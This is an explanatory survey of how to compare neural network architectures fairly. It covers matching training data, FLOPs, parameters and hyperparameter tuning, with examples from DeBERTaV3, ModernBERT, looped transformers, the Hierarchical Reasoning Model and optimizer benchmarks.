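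DeBERTaV3 also has a different kind of attention, which uses separate vectors for a token's content and its relative position. Antoun and colleagues credit both the attention and the objective for the higher scores, but their experiment can't separate the two effects. That would take four models, with each architecture trained on each objective. In an earlier experiment, the same team trained a DeBERTaV3 and a RoBERTa-type model on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and token count (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023, *Data-Efficient French Language Modeling with CamemBERTa*). DeBERTaV3 scored 81.15 on question answering and the RoBERTa-type model scored 75.14, but again the objective changed along with the architecture.

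*Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (Znotins, 2026) at least removes the difference in token budget by training DeBERTaV3, ModernBERT and RoBERTa on the same corpus, with the same tokenizer and 100 billion tokens each. DeBERTaV3 was again the best overall. For example, it picked the right sense of an ambiguous word 78.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the ModernBERT model nearest in size and 71.4% for RoBERTa.

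ModernBERT's lead over RoBERTa held up less well. It was 11 points ahead on question answering but behind on sentiment, grammar and finding names. The data still did not match completely, because ModernBERT's recipe set aside 20 billion tokens of training for a small selection of longer, better documents. Znotins ran no search tests.

DeBERTaV3's poor search results offer another way to separate the effects of architecture and training objective. Antoun and colleagues suspect the architecture, because it may lack a good way to combine token vectors into one document vector. Shtopko and colleagues attribute the results to the objective, because training a model only to detect replaced tokens doesn't require it to encode which word each token is.

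The evidence favours Shtopko and colleagues. Weller and colleagues report that an older DeBERTa trained on masked words scores 56.4 on the English version of MTEB, slightly above their own encoder of similar size (56.0). Shtopko and colleagues also trained a small model with DeBERTa's attention and replaced-token detection, but added a second task, predicting each token from the vectors of two tokens on either side of it. It scored 51.1 on MTEB, level with encoders of its size trained on masked words. Giving the second task more weight improved search but lowered GLUE scores. Replaced-token detection therefore probably causes the failure in search, and it may also account for some of DeBERTaV3's lead elsewhere.

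### How ModernBERT's authors have followed up

The ModernBERT paper had proposed adding replaced-token detection to its recipe. The closest thing to a reply to the French study is *mmBERT* (Marone, Weller and colleagues, 2025), whose co-author Orion Weller led the selection of ModernBERT's training data. *mmBERT* left models with replaced-token detection out of its main comparison because of their weak search results. The multilingual DeBERTaV3 averaged 42.5 on multilingual MTEB, against 54.1 for the paper's own model. This agrees with the French search results but doesn't address DeBERTaV3's lead on the other tasks.

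Weller and colleagues also rebuilt ModernBERT with public text and a slightly different recipe. Their models scored 88.9 and 90.8 on GLUE, compared with 88.4 and 90.4 for the originals, so ModernBERT's undisclosed training text isn't necessary for such scores. They did not train a DeBERTaV3 on the public text, so ModernBERT's claimed advantage over DeBERTaV3 remains untested in English with matched data.

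Their main experiment matches data more closely than the French study does. They trained pairs of encoders and decoders (the kind of transformer that generates text) in six sizes. The models in each pair had the same training text, shape and recipe, and differed only in the direction of attention and the training objective. An encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2 on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2. Decoders were better at generating text.

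Weller and colleagues then switched the decoders to bidirectional attention and trained them on another 50 billion tokens to fill in blanks, so the attention and the objective again changed together. In search, the converted decoder with 400 million parameters scored 41.4, still below the encoder's 42.2.

### Filtered text and saturated benchmarks

Antoun and colleagues trained the second French ModernBERT to test how much the data matters, keeping the architecture and token budget the same. They had Meta's Llama 3 rate 200,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, then trained a smaller model to imitate these ratings and applied it to a much larger collection. After further filtering and some additions, the new corpus held about 1 trillion tokens, more than three times the size of the old one.

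The new model reached its final level sooner, but its scores hardly changed. It gained 0.60 points on exact match in question answering and lost 0.23 on finding names, both within the variation between seeds. Antoun and colleagues suggest that extra data may bring diminishing returns, or that the benchmarks may be nearly saturated, meaning that better models can no longer score much higher on them. Saturation would also weaken the retest of the architecture, because a real gain might not show in the scores.

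DeBERTaV3 scored 1.5 to 3 points higher than ModernBERT on inference and question answering, so the benchmarks can't be completely saturated. Better text made a clear difference in the study's own test of searching long documents, where the model trained on the filtered corpus averaged 25.8, against 10.4 for the one trained on the original corpus. After further training on long texts from the same two sources, the averages were 34.3 and 22.6. The RoBERTa-type model scored 28.4 on this test, more than the ModernBERT trained on the same corpus, even though that ModernBERT could read eight times as much text at once.

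Fine-tuning may also hide differences that pretraining produced. In *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026) compared French ModernBERTs pretrained on randomly selected text with ones pretrained on deliberately diverse text. When they froze the pretrained parameters and trained only a small output head for each task, the models pretrained on diverse text scored up to 10 points higher on some tasks. Small differences on the French benchmarks after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that two corpora, or two architectures, are equally good.

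### Supervision against attention in image matching

The same problem arises with images, where a new design often comes with a new form of supervision, the correct answers supplied during training. *Supervision, Not Architecture* (Sharma, 2026) studied local features, distinctive points in a photograph that a program can find again in another photograph of the same scene. The strongest published transformer for this task, RDD, uses deformable attention, in which the model learns which parts of the image to use when processing each position. Its developers had also trained it on a different kind of image pair, so its high scores could have come from either the attention design or the training data.

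Sharma varied the supervision and the attention separately. The original supervision relied mainly on artificially distorted copies of a single image, for which the movement of each point is known. The new supervision used pairs of real photographs, with matching points calculated from measured depth. The standard attention in this study averages neighbouring positions to save computation. The pose score, out of 100, measures how well the camera's position can be recovered from the matches, and the matching score is the share of matches within one pixel.

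| Model | Supervision | Pose score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | distorted copies | 20.42 | 0.282 |
| Standard attention | measured depth | 25.20 | 0.283 |
| With deformable attention added | distorted copies | – | 0.203 |
| With deformable attention added | measured depth | 24.82 | 0.237 |
| Convolutional network | distorted copies | 32.35 | 0.304 |

Changing the supervision raised the pose score by 4.78 points, while adding deformable attention lowered it by 0.38. Each figure comes from a single run, and two runs of one deformable model differed by about a point, so the attention made no detectable difference. The 4.78-point gain is large enough to be real, but it is less certain that the supervision caused it, because the photographs also changed and the new runs were about 1.5 times as long. The pose test also uses photographs from the same collection as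 the new training pairs, though of other scenes.

The title overstates the results in the table. Deformable attention lowered the matching score by 0.079 with the old supervision and 0.046 with the new, while the new supervision changed the standard model's score by only 0.001. The older convolutional network, which processes images with small sliding filters, also beat the standard transformer by almost 12 points on the pose test with the same training images. That gap is more than twice the gain from the new supervision. Sharma limits the negative result to deformable attention under this training method and suggests testing it next under the kind of supervision its supporters used.

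## Matching parameters, compute and running time

Once both models train on the same text, the tester has to decide how large to make them and how long to train them. Papers call two models matched when any one of these quantities is equal:

- parameters
- training tokens
- training FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications)
- running time, in hours or GPU-hours
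- memory, both for the parameters and for the text a model is working on
- inference cost, the computation or time needed to generate each token

Two models of the same shape match on all six quantities. When the architectures differ, equalizing one quantity usually makes another unequal, so which design performs better can depend on which quantity is matched.

### Counting FLOPs

Most papers estimate training compute as

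C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about 4 more. N usually leaves out the embedding table, because the model only looks up entries in it.

The estimate omits the part of attention that uses no parameters. In each layer, the two steps of attention, scoring tokens and summing their contents, each take about 2 × width × sequence length FLOPs, where width is the number of values in a token's vector. Adding the steps and multiplying by three to include the backward pass gives 12 × width × sequence length per layer. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, include this term in their accounting:

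FLOPs per token = 6N + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

A transformer with 24 layers and a width of 2048 has about 1.2 billion parameters. Its training compute per token, in billions of FLOPs, depends heavily on the sequence length:

| Sequence length | 6N | Attention term | Total | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 8% |
| 32,768 | 7.2 | 19.3 | 26.5 | 73% |

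The usual estimate, 6ND, is nearly right at 1,024 tokens but leaves out almost three-quarters of the computation at 32,768. Text-generating models don't use later tokens, and software that skips them halves the attention term that 6ND omits. Even then, that term exceeds 6N at the longer length. A design that replaces attention with a less compute-intensive operation can therefore use far less compute than a baseline with the same 6ND.

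Equal FLOPs don't guarantee equal running time either. The French ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 needed very different GPU-hours per token, largely because of software.

### Running the same layers four times

Looped transformers, like CoTFormer, run the same layers several times, so they do more computation than a standard transformer with the same number of parameters. If the 24 layers above run four times for every token, the model still has 1.2 billion parameters but does as much computation as a 96-layer transformer with 4.8 billion. The table compares four designs at a sequence length of 1,024, with 2 bytes for each stored number.

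| | 24 layers, once | 24 layers, four times | 96 layers, once | 6 layers, four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
| Training FLOPs per token (billions) | 7.8 | 31.2 | 31.2 | 7.8 |
| Tokens for 7.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (billions) | 100 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Memory for parameters (GB) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| Memory for 1,024 tokens of text (GB) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

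The last row covers the key-value cache, which stores the keys and values that attention needs from earlier tokens. Each time a layer runs, it adds a separate set of entries to the cache.

A paper that compares the looped 24-layer model with the plain 24-layer model can truthfully report equal parameters, even though the looped model uses four times as much compute per token. Comparing the looped model with the plain 96-layer model equalizes compute but gives the baseline four times as many parameters.

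Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that in a 20-layer model with 1.1 billion parameters, running 16 of the layers eight times multiplies the FLOPs needed to generate a token by 6.4. An 80 GB GPU then has room for 16 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once, down from 105.

Matching several quantities at once is possible but changes something else. *SMELT* (2026) closely matches parameters, FLOPs per token and cache in mixture-of-experts models. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many feed-forward blocks, called experts, so adding experts increases the parameter count but adds almost no compute. One looped model runs 6 of its 12 layers twice, for 18 layer runs. To offset the extra compute, its vectors shrink from 1,280 to 1,056 values, since 18 × 1,056² is within about 2% of 12 × 1,280². The looped model therefore differs from its baseline in width as well as in looping.

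### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

A widely publicized claim from 2025 led to a test that equalized parameters but not compute. Sapient, a company in Singapore, reported that its Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 27 million parameters. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new input.

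Sapient attributed its results to an architecture inspired by the brain. A slow module handles planning, a fast module works out details, and the two take turns updating a shared internal state. In each round of an outer loop around these modules, the model produces an answer and estimates whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds its work into the next round for refinement.

ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 hidden puzzles in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, and the model scored 32%. The claimed 41% came from the 400 public evaluation puzzles, and the two sets are not calibrated to be equally hard. ARC Prize calls the 9-point drop "on the high side of normal variation" and says that an overfitted model might have fallen to about 10%. With 100 puzzles, a score of 32% has a standard error of almost 5 points. The result broadly supports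 Sapient's number, but it is not a direct replication.

ARC Prize then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer, also of about 27 million parameters, and kept the rest of the system. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM. The two were level when the outer loop ran once. HRM led when the loop ran more than once, though its lead narrowed at higher numbers of runs.

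As ARC Prize points out, HRM used more compute than the transformer, which may explain part of its lead. HRM also ran with its developers' settings, while nobody had tuned the transformer. Both differences favoured HRM, so the 5-point lead is more likely to overstate the hierarchy's contribution than understate it. Testing whether the hierarchy contributes anything would require a tuned transformer with the same compute. Extra compute might not help, though, since HRM did worse when ARC Prize raised or lowered the number of steps its modules took in each round.

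### Where HRM's score came from

The outer loop had a much larger effect than the hierarchy. One round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and eight rounds doubled it. ARC Prize doesn't report the training compute of these runs, so they can't show how much refinement would help at equal compute.

Another experiment at least equalizes compute at test time. A model trained with up to 16 refinement rounds but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one, so the improvement came from training with refinement.

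HRM's training data also affected its score. The model trained on the example pairs from the puzzles it was later tested on, but not on the test answers. When ARC Prize removed all other puzzles from training, the score fell from 41% to 31%, so most of it depended on those pairs. Training on rotated, reflected and recoloured copies of the puzzles also helped a lot, but 300 copies of each puzzle worked almost as well as the 1,000 Sapient used. An ordinary transformer can use the same data and the same refinement loop, which is why its score came so close to HRM's.

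In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, a critique from MIT, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found much the same on hard Sudoku puzzles, where a single eight-layer module did about as well as HRM's two four-layer modules. Letting the model stop at test time once it estimated that it had solved the puzzle raised its Sudoku score from about 55% to over 90%, whereas ARC Prize found that the number of refinement rounds at test time had little effect. Sudoku and ARC puzzles may differ in this respect.

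Later designs kept the refinement but dropped the hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) describes one of them, the Tiny Recursive Model, as a single small network applied repeatedly. The model has 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

### Comparing loss-compute curves

HRM's case leaves open whether repeating layers is a good use of compute. Training one looped and one plain model on the same compute budget can mislead, because the chosen size may suit one design better than the other. A model that is too small for its budget improves little with more text, and one that is too large is trained on too little.

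Testers can avoid this problem by training several sizes at each of several budgets and keeping the lowest loss at each budget. These lowest losses form the loss-compute frontier. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, describe it with the formula

L(C) = E + A × (C/C₀)^(−γ)

Here E is the loss that remains however much compute C the model gets, C₀ is a reference budget, A sets the height of the curve, and γ sets how fast the loss falls. The compute multiplier of a new design is the compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new design needs. A multiplier of 1.25 means the baseline needs 25% more compute. If only A improves, the multiplier is the same at every budget, while a better γ makes it grow with the budget.

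Rather than repeat the full search at every size, Chen and colleagues fitted a training recipe for each architecture on small models and then trained a series of larger ones with it. They tuned the architectures separately, in up to four stages:

1. They searched the basic hyperparameters on a small model with 1 billion training tokens.
2. They found the best number of tokens per parameter, which was 5 for the plain transformer and 6 for most other designs.
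3. For models that grow during training, they chose when to add the extra layer runs.
4. They fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models get larger.

Their models have opening, middle and closing blocks of layers, and only the middle block repeats. Before each pass through the middle block and before the closing block, a "boundary operator" rescales the vectors and adds the opening block's output. The table shows compute as a multiple of the plain transformer's. Values marked "about" follow from ratios that Chen and colleagues report.

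| Design | At 10¹⁸ FLOPs | At 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain but deeper | about 1.08 | about 1.08 |
| Boundary operator, no loop | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Middle block run twice | about 1.10 | about 1.26 |
| Two separate middle blocks | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Looped, growing from two passes to four | about 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Separate blocks, growing from two to four | 1.30 | 1.55 |

At equal FLOPs, the looped model and the model with the boundary operator but no loop beat the plain transformer by almost the same margin, so looping alone seems to add nothing here. Two separate middle blocks use the same FLOPs as one block run twice and perform better, so sharing parameters wastes 6–8% of the compute. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues measured training time instead of FLOPs.

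Growing the network brings the largest gain, but it also changes the training schedule. A grown model with 7.4 billion parameters matched the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on a set of benchmarks with roughly 20 times less compute. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and was trained on different data, and Chen and colleagues call this figure indicative rather than controlled. Using fitted curves, they estimate the advantage at 1.8 times over their own plain transformers trained on the same data.

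### Looping at equal FLOPs

Schwethelm and colleagues found that looped models do worse than unlooped ones at equal FLOPs. They trained 116 models at six compute budgets. Every model ran 20 layers per token, counting repeats, so models with more loops had fewer distinct layers. On the loss-compute frontier, loss was 0.03 to 0.06 higher with two loops than with none, and 0.09 to 0.12 higher with eight. They used the same training recipe for all architectures, after a sweep showed that the best learning rate was about the same for each.

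They also estimate the benefit of repeating a block, counting a block that runs r times as r^φ separate blocks. If φ were 1, repeating a block would be as good as adding new ones, and if it were 0, repetition would achieve nothing. The fitted value is 0.46, so running a block four times is equivalent to having about 1.9 separate blocks. A four-loop model with 410 million parameters performs like a plain model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion.

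Having the loops pass on information through hyper-connections, which carry two parallel streams, raised φ to 0.65. The model with two loops then matched or beat the plain model at some budgets. But the plain model didn't have hyper-connections, so this comparison favours looping.

*Truncate or Not?* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same basic design and recipe in nearly 600 runs. Under its fitted law, no looping is also best when model size is free to vary, but two loops come close. At each of three compute budgets, matched between models and run with three seeds per model, the two-loop model's loss was at most 0.008 higher than the plain model's, with 27–32% fewer parameters. A two-loop model given 8% more compute than the plain model had a loss 0.007 lower.

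Xiong's and Schwethelm's looped models add the opening block's output before each pass but not before the closing block. Chen and colleagues' looped model adds it in both places, which may explain part of their disagreement with the other two. When Chen and colleagues left out the addition before the closing block, their model's loss rose from 3.270 to 3.291, moving it from better to worse than a plain transformer with equal FLOPs, whose loss was 3.277.

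Xiong and colleagues also studied running the backward pass through only the last few loops, a shortcut many looped models use to save compute. With eight loops fixed in advance, training only the last two reached the same loss with about a third less compute. But each loop takes about one unit of compute forward and two backward, so eight loops with two trained take 12 units, the same as four loops with all four trained. The four-loop models had lower losses at all five sizes tested, so the shortcut helps only if the number of loops can't change.

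### Recurrence from token to token

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, tested a different kind of repetition. Their model passes each token's final vector on to the next token and inserts an extra "thought" step between tokens, using the same layers. They compared it with a plain transformer twice as deep and with a model that runs its layers twice. All three run the same number of layers per generated token. The scores are in bits per byte, a form of validation loss that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, and lower is better.

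| Matched quantity | Compared model | Score | Plain, double depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOPs, smallest budget | recurrent | 0.783 | 0.769 |
| Training FLOPs, largest budget | recurrent | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| Distinct training tokens, smallest budget | recurrent | 0.783 | 0.798 |
| Distinct training tokens, larger budget | recurrent | 0.718 | 0.730 |
| Training FLOPs, smallest budget | layers run twice | 0.777 | 0.769 |
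| Training FLOPs, largest budget | layers run twice | 0.729 | 0.717 |

The recurrent model did better than the plain model when both trained on the same number of tokens, but worse at equal FLOPs, because it uses more compute per token and so trained on about half as much text. By the largest budget it had almost matched the plain model, with about 46% fewer parameters. The model that ran its layers twice did worse than the plain model at every FLOP budget, and the gap widened as the budget grew.

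Huang and colleagues connect their measured results without fitting a curve, and they use one recipe from earlier work rather than tuning each design. They also omit the recurrent model's first pass over the text from their FLOP count, which understates the compute that model used. Given these uncertainties, a gap of 0.001 is too small to rank the two designs at the largest budget.

### When size or data is limited

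The plain transformer's advantage depends on the freedom to add parameters. If a model has to fit on a particular device, extra compute can only go into more tokens or more loops. For a fixed model size, Xiong and colleagues found that the best number of loops rises from one to two and then to four as the compute budget grows. At large budgets, their law predicts that the best way to use ten times the compute is with about 1.7 times the loops and 5.8 times the tokens.

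*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) also reports that looping helps models trained on far more text than is optimal for their size. Looping reduced both the tokens and the total FLOPs needed to reach a given loss, compared with curves fitted to plain transformers.

Looped models also do better than unlooped ones when training text is scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, and the best number of loops rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. A looped model reached the best loss of a larger unlooped model with 2.2 times less compute, even after they retuned the larger model's weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting. Adding separate copies of the block did not give this benefit. Chen and colleagues suggest that overfitting depends on the number of parameters a model stores, however often it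 uses them.

The choice of test can also change the result. *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Saunshi and colleagues compared 12 layers run twice with 24 separate layers, training each model on 250 billion tokens. The looped model had worse perplexity (7.90 against 7.40) but scored higher on mathematical word problems (34.3 against 29.3). Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on such problems, although they trained their models on at most 47 billion tokens.

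## Choosing hyperparameters: one shared recipe or separate tuning

With data and compute matched, the tester still has to choose hyperparameters, either through a shared recipe or by tuning each design separately. These invented validation losses show how much can depend on the choice:

| Learning rate | Baseline | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 2.86 | 2.92 |
| 0.001 | 2.80 | 2.83 |
| 0.003 | 2.84 | 2.78 |
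| 0.01 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

If both models use the baseline's best learning rate, 0.001, the new design is 0.03 worse. If both use the new design's best rate, 0.003, it is 0.06 better. If each model uses its own best rate, the baseline scores 2.80 and the new design 2.78, so the new design is 0.02 better.

A shared recipe takes little compute and prevents either design from winning because someone worked harder on its settings. But the values usually come from earlier work on the baseline, so they tend to suit the baseline and designs that resemble it. Separate tuning lets each design use settings chosen for it, but it needs many more runs, and the result depends on which values the search covers and how many it tries.

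### Forty modifications under one recipe

The best-known test with a shared recipe comes from Google. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) retrained more than 40 published variants of the transformer. Their baseline followed Google's T5, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. They trained each model on about 34 billion tokens, then fine-tuned it on three tasks, including the SuperGLUE set of language-understanding tests. Where they could, they kept either the parameter count or the FLOPs close to the baseline's. The table shows some of the results.

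| Model | Parameters (millions) | Final loss | Training steps per second | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 223 | 1.838 | 3.50 | 71.66 |
| SwiGLU (another feed-forward function) | 223 | 1.789 | 3.53 | 76.00 |
| RMS normalization (a simpler rescaling) | 223 | 1.821 | 3.68 | 75.45 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (several output distributions combined) | 232 | 1.821 | 2.24 | 76.77 |
| Switch Transformer (a mixture of experts) | 1,100 | 1.758 | 3.18 | 75.38 |
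| Evolved Transformer (layout found by automated search) | 217 | 1.863 | 3.09 | 73.67 |
| Transparent attention (extra links between encoder layers) | 223 | 1.874 | 3.33 | 54.31 |
| Universal Transformer (one block repeated) | 84 | 2.053 | 0.88 | 70.13 |

Most of the changes brought no meaningful gain. Some that helped were small changes, such as SwiGLU and RMS normalization, both of which Meta's Llama models later adopted. Others added parameters or slowed training. The rest came from people working in the codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that a gain can depend on details of the code or on a recipe that developed alongside the design. Errors in reimplementing the changes are less likely to explain the results, since the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and all six who replied confirmed that the new code was correct.

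The recipe was not quite the same for every model. ReZero and Fixup, which change how a network is initialized, did so badly with the baseline's optimizer that the team used a different one for them. Both still performed worse than the baseline.

Narang and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that poor hyperparameter settings explain the other failures. First, they argue that a useful change should work without special settings. That is a reasonable standard for someone who wants to add a new part to an existing model. Second, they argue that if settings were the problem, the shared settings would have suited a few of the designs by chance. This is less convincing, because those settings came from T5 and were more likely to suit the baseline than a design with a different structure.

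The study tuned only one design, the Universal Transformer. Partway through training, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. Of 25 further configurations, 23 did no better than the first attempt, and the best reached 2.265, which closed about 60% of the gap. This improvement did not come from tuning alone, since the successful configurations also cut the number of passes through the block from 16 to 2 and made the model slightly larger. The baseline had no such search here, so the comparison favored the Universal Transformer. The result is good evidence against that design at this size, but little evidence about the dozens of designs that nobody tuned.

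The survey ends with four recommendations for anyone proposing a modification:

- try it in several unrelated codebases
- test it on a wide range of tasks
- keep hyperparameters fixed as far as possible, or at least measure how much the result depends on them
- report the average and spread of several runs

Zhao and colleagues also used a fixed recipe for their 2026 survey at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters.

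### Tuning the old design as hard as the new ones

Four years before the T5 survey, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) at DeepMind had tuned each architecture separately. Their paper, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, compared recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997. Earlier papers had reported better scores for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, which an automated search had picked from thousands of candidates.

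The team gave the designs equal numbers of parameters and used Vizier, a Google program, to tune six or seven hyperparameters for each. These included the learning rate and several dropout rates. Dropout randomly sets values to zero during training to limit overfitting. Vizier fits a statistical model to the finished runs and uses it to pick promising settings for the next ones. The table gives perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of text, for models with 24 or 25 million parameters.

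| Design | Earlier published result | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, had the most to gain and went from last to first. Melis and colleagues suspect that the RHN improved less because its inventors had already tuned it thoroughly while developing it. Tuning does not account for all of the LSTM's 20-point improvement, because the 78.4 dates from 2014 and the later LSTM also used newer techniques. One of these was sharing parameters between input and output, without which it scored 63.2.

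The LSTM's lead over NAS is also less secure because the team tuned LSTMs with one, two and four layers, but NAS with only one. The lead of 1.4 exceeds the difference of 1.0 that the team judged reliable after retraining their best models with other seeds, but the one-layer LSTM scored 59.5, almost the same as NAS. On a second dataset, Wikitext-2, the one-layer LSTM did have a clear lead (65.9 against 69.8).

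Results on that second collection also showed that good settings may not carry over to other data. With the settings chosen for the Penn Treebank, the LSTM scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, about 10 points worse than after a search on Wikitext-2 itself. On a third data set, none of the tuned models matched the best published RHN, probably because the team had the resources for only about a tenth of the training that the RHN had received.

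One of these searches took about 1,500 trials. An exhaustive grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would have taken 5⁶ = 15,625. (The paper's figure of nearly 8,000 comes from mistakenly calculating 6⁵.) Either number of full runs would be infeasible for a large language model.

### When poor tuning hurts the new design

Poor tuning can make a new design look worse than it is, as it did with the LSTM, an old baseline. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) studied Mamba, which compresses what it has read into a memory of fixed size, and Hyena, which replaces attention with long filters. The main test was associative recall, in which the model reads a list of paired symbols, such as "A 6, C 7, D 2", and must then give the partner of each symbol it is asked about.

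Earlier experiments by Arora and colleagues had suggested that models like Mamba and Hyena can solve this task only if their vectors have about as many values as the list has tokens. Okpekpe and Orvieto trained over 3,000 models, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, and found that the results depended heavily on the learning rate. Attention did well over a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and close to perfect in a narrow band, which the earlier grid of learning rates could miss. With a finer grid, Mamba solved the task on lists far longer than its vectors. Hyena still lagged well behind attention when its vectors were small, so tuning explains only part of the earlier result.

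A narrow band also means that equal search budgets don't give equal chances. If good learning rates make up a share p of the range searched, k random trials find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Ten random hyperparameter trials have a 99.9% chance of finding at least one working setting for a design that works in half the search range. If the design works in only 5% of the range, the chance is 40% with ten trials and 92% with fifty.

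The narrow band of hyperparameters that work well is a drawback of the design, because a team that can afford only one large run can't search for it. A tester should therefore report both the best score and how quickly the score drops as the hyperparameters move away from their best values.

A shared learning rate can even create a false trend. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gives an example from LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices whose size depends on their rank. The experiment measured how strongly a model picked up a liking for cats from another model's output. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks and found the effect strongest at middle ranks. The later study reproduced this pattern, then tuned the rate for each rank. With tuning, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks and fell steadily as the rank rose.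 The lowest ranks had seemed weak only because they needed a much higher learning rate than the shared one.

### Separate tuning at larger scale

The optimizer study by Wen and colleagues, in which most of the claimed speedups disappeared, shows how to tune separately without running a full search at every size. It had three stages:

1. At six combinations of small model and token budget, the team varied one hyperparameter at a time. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
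2. They worked out which hyperparameters had a best value that changed with model size or token budget, and searched only those at six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values and used it to predict settings for larger models.

For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the formula for each hyperparameter h was

h = α × N^(−A) × D^(−B) + β

where α, β, A and B are fitted numbers. As a check, the team ran the full first-stage search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss it found.

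The searches found that the best settings differed widely between optimizers. Lion, for example, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value would have handicapped at least one of them. In one comparison, doubling the optimizer Soap's learning rate from its best value eliminated its lead over another optimizer, Mars. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned their AdamW baseline separately, and their claimed speedup was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured. This supports the view that weak baselines inflated the other claims.

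Two careful hyperparameter searches can rank the same optimizers differently, because a "tuned" score is only the best score within the range searched. A benchmark by Semenov and colleagues placed Mars ahead of the optimizer Muon, but Wen and colleagues found the reverse and attributed the disagreement mainly to batch size. Semenov and colleagues' most thorough searches used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, which suited their few GPUs, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. For larger models, Semenov and colleagues reused learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002 from their smaller models, while Wen and colleagues searched again and generally preferred 0.004 to 0.008. Wen and colleagues' explanation is only one side's account, but it is plausible.

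### The THEIA correction

Papers sometimes misreport the settings they used. *THEIA* (Li, 2026) introduced a small network with separate modules for arithmetic, ordering, sets and logic. The network learns a logic with three truth values: true, false and unknown. It learned the rules in 7.9 minutes, 6.5 times as fast as an ordinary transformer of similar size, which took 51.5 minutes. An early version of the paper said that both models had used the same optimizer settings.

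Before releasing the code, Li checked the records of the original runs and found that this was wrong. THEIA had trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 4,096, and the transformer with 0.0005 and 2,048. The documentation of a script that launched the runs had described these settings incorrectly. Li kept the numbers and corrected the label. The paper now calls this a comparison of "development defaults", meaning the settings each model happened to have while Li was building it.

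Li then trained the transformer with settings more usual for transformers, including a lower learning rate that rises gradually at the start. It now needed 28.8 minutes, which reduced THEIA's advantage to about 3.6 times. One of the eight transformer runs with the old settings had never learned all the rules, but the same seed learned them all with the new settings. When Li gave both models the transformer's new settings, THEIA took 9.9 minutes and the transformer 48.7, a ratio of 4.9.

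The last two ratios are hard to reconcile. Li attributes the difference to the transformer's settings, which slowed THEIA by about 25%. But the transformer's time also changed, from 28.8 to 48.7 minutes, under what Li describes as the same recipe. Dividing the 28.8 minutes by THEIA's 9.9 would give a ratio of only 2.9. Li notes that nobody has yet compared the two models with each at its own best settings. THEIA is probably faster on this task, but the evidence doesn't support a precise figure.

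### How much unequal effort is worth

Suppose that two designs are equally good, and that randomly chosen settings give each of them scores that follow a normal distribution. The more settings a tester tries, the higher the best score will be. For k trials, the best score is on average m standard deviations above the mean, where

m = ∫ x × k × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. If the scores have a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 2, the results are:

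| Trials (k) | Standard deviations above the mean (m) | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.1 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 63.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 64.5 |
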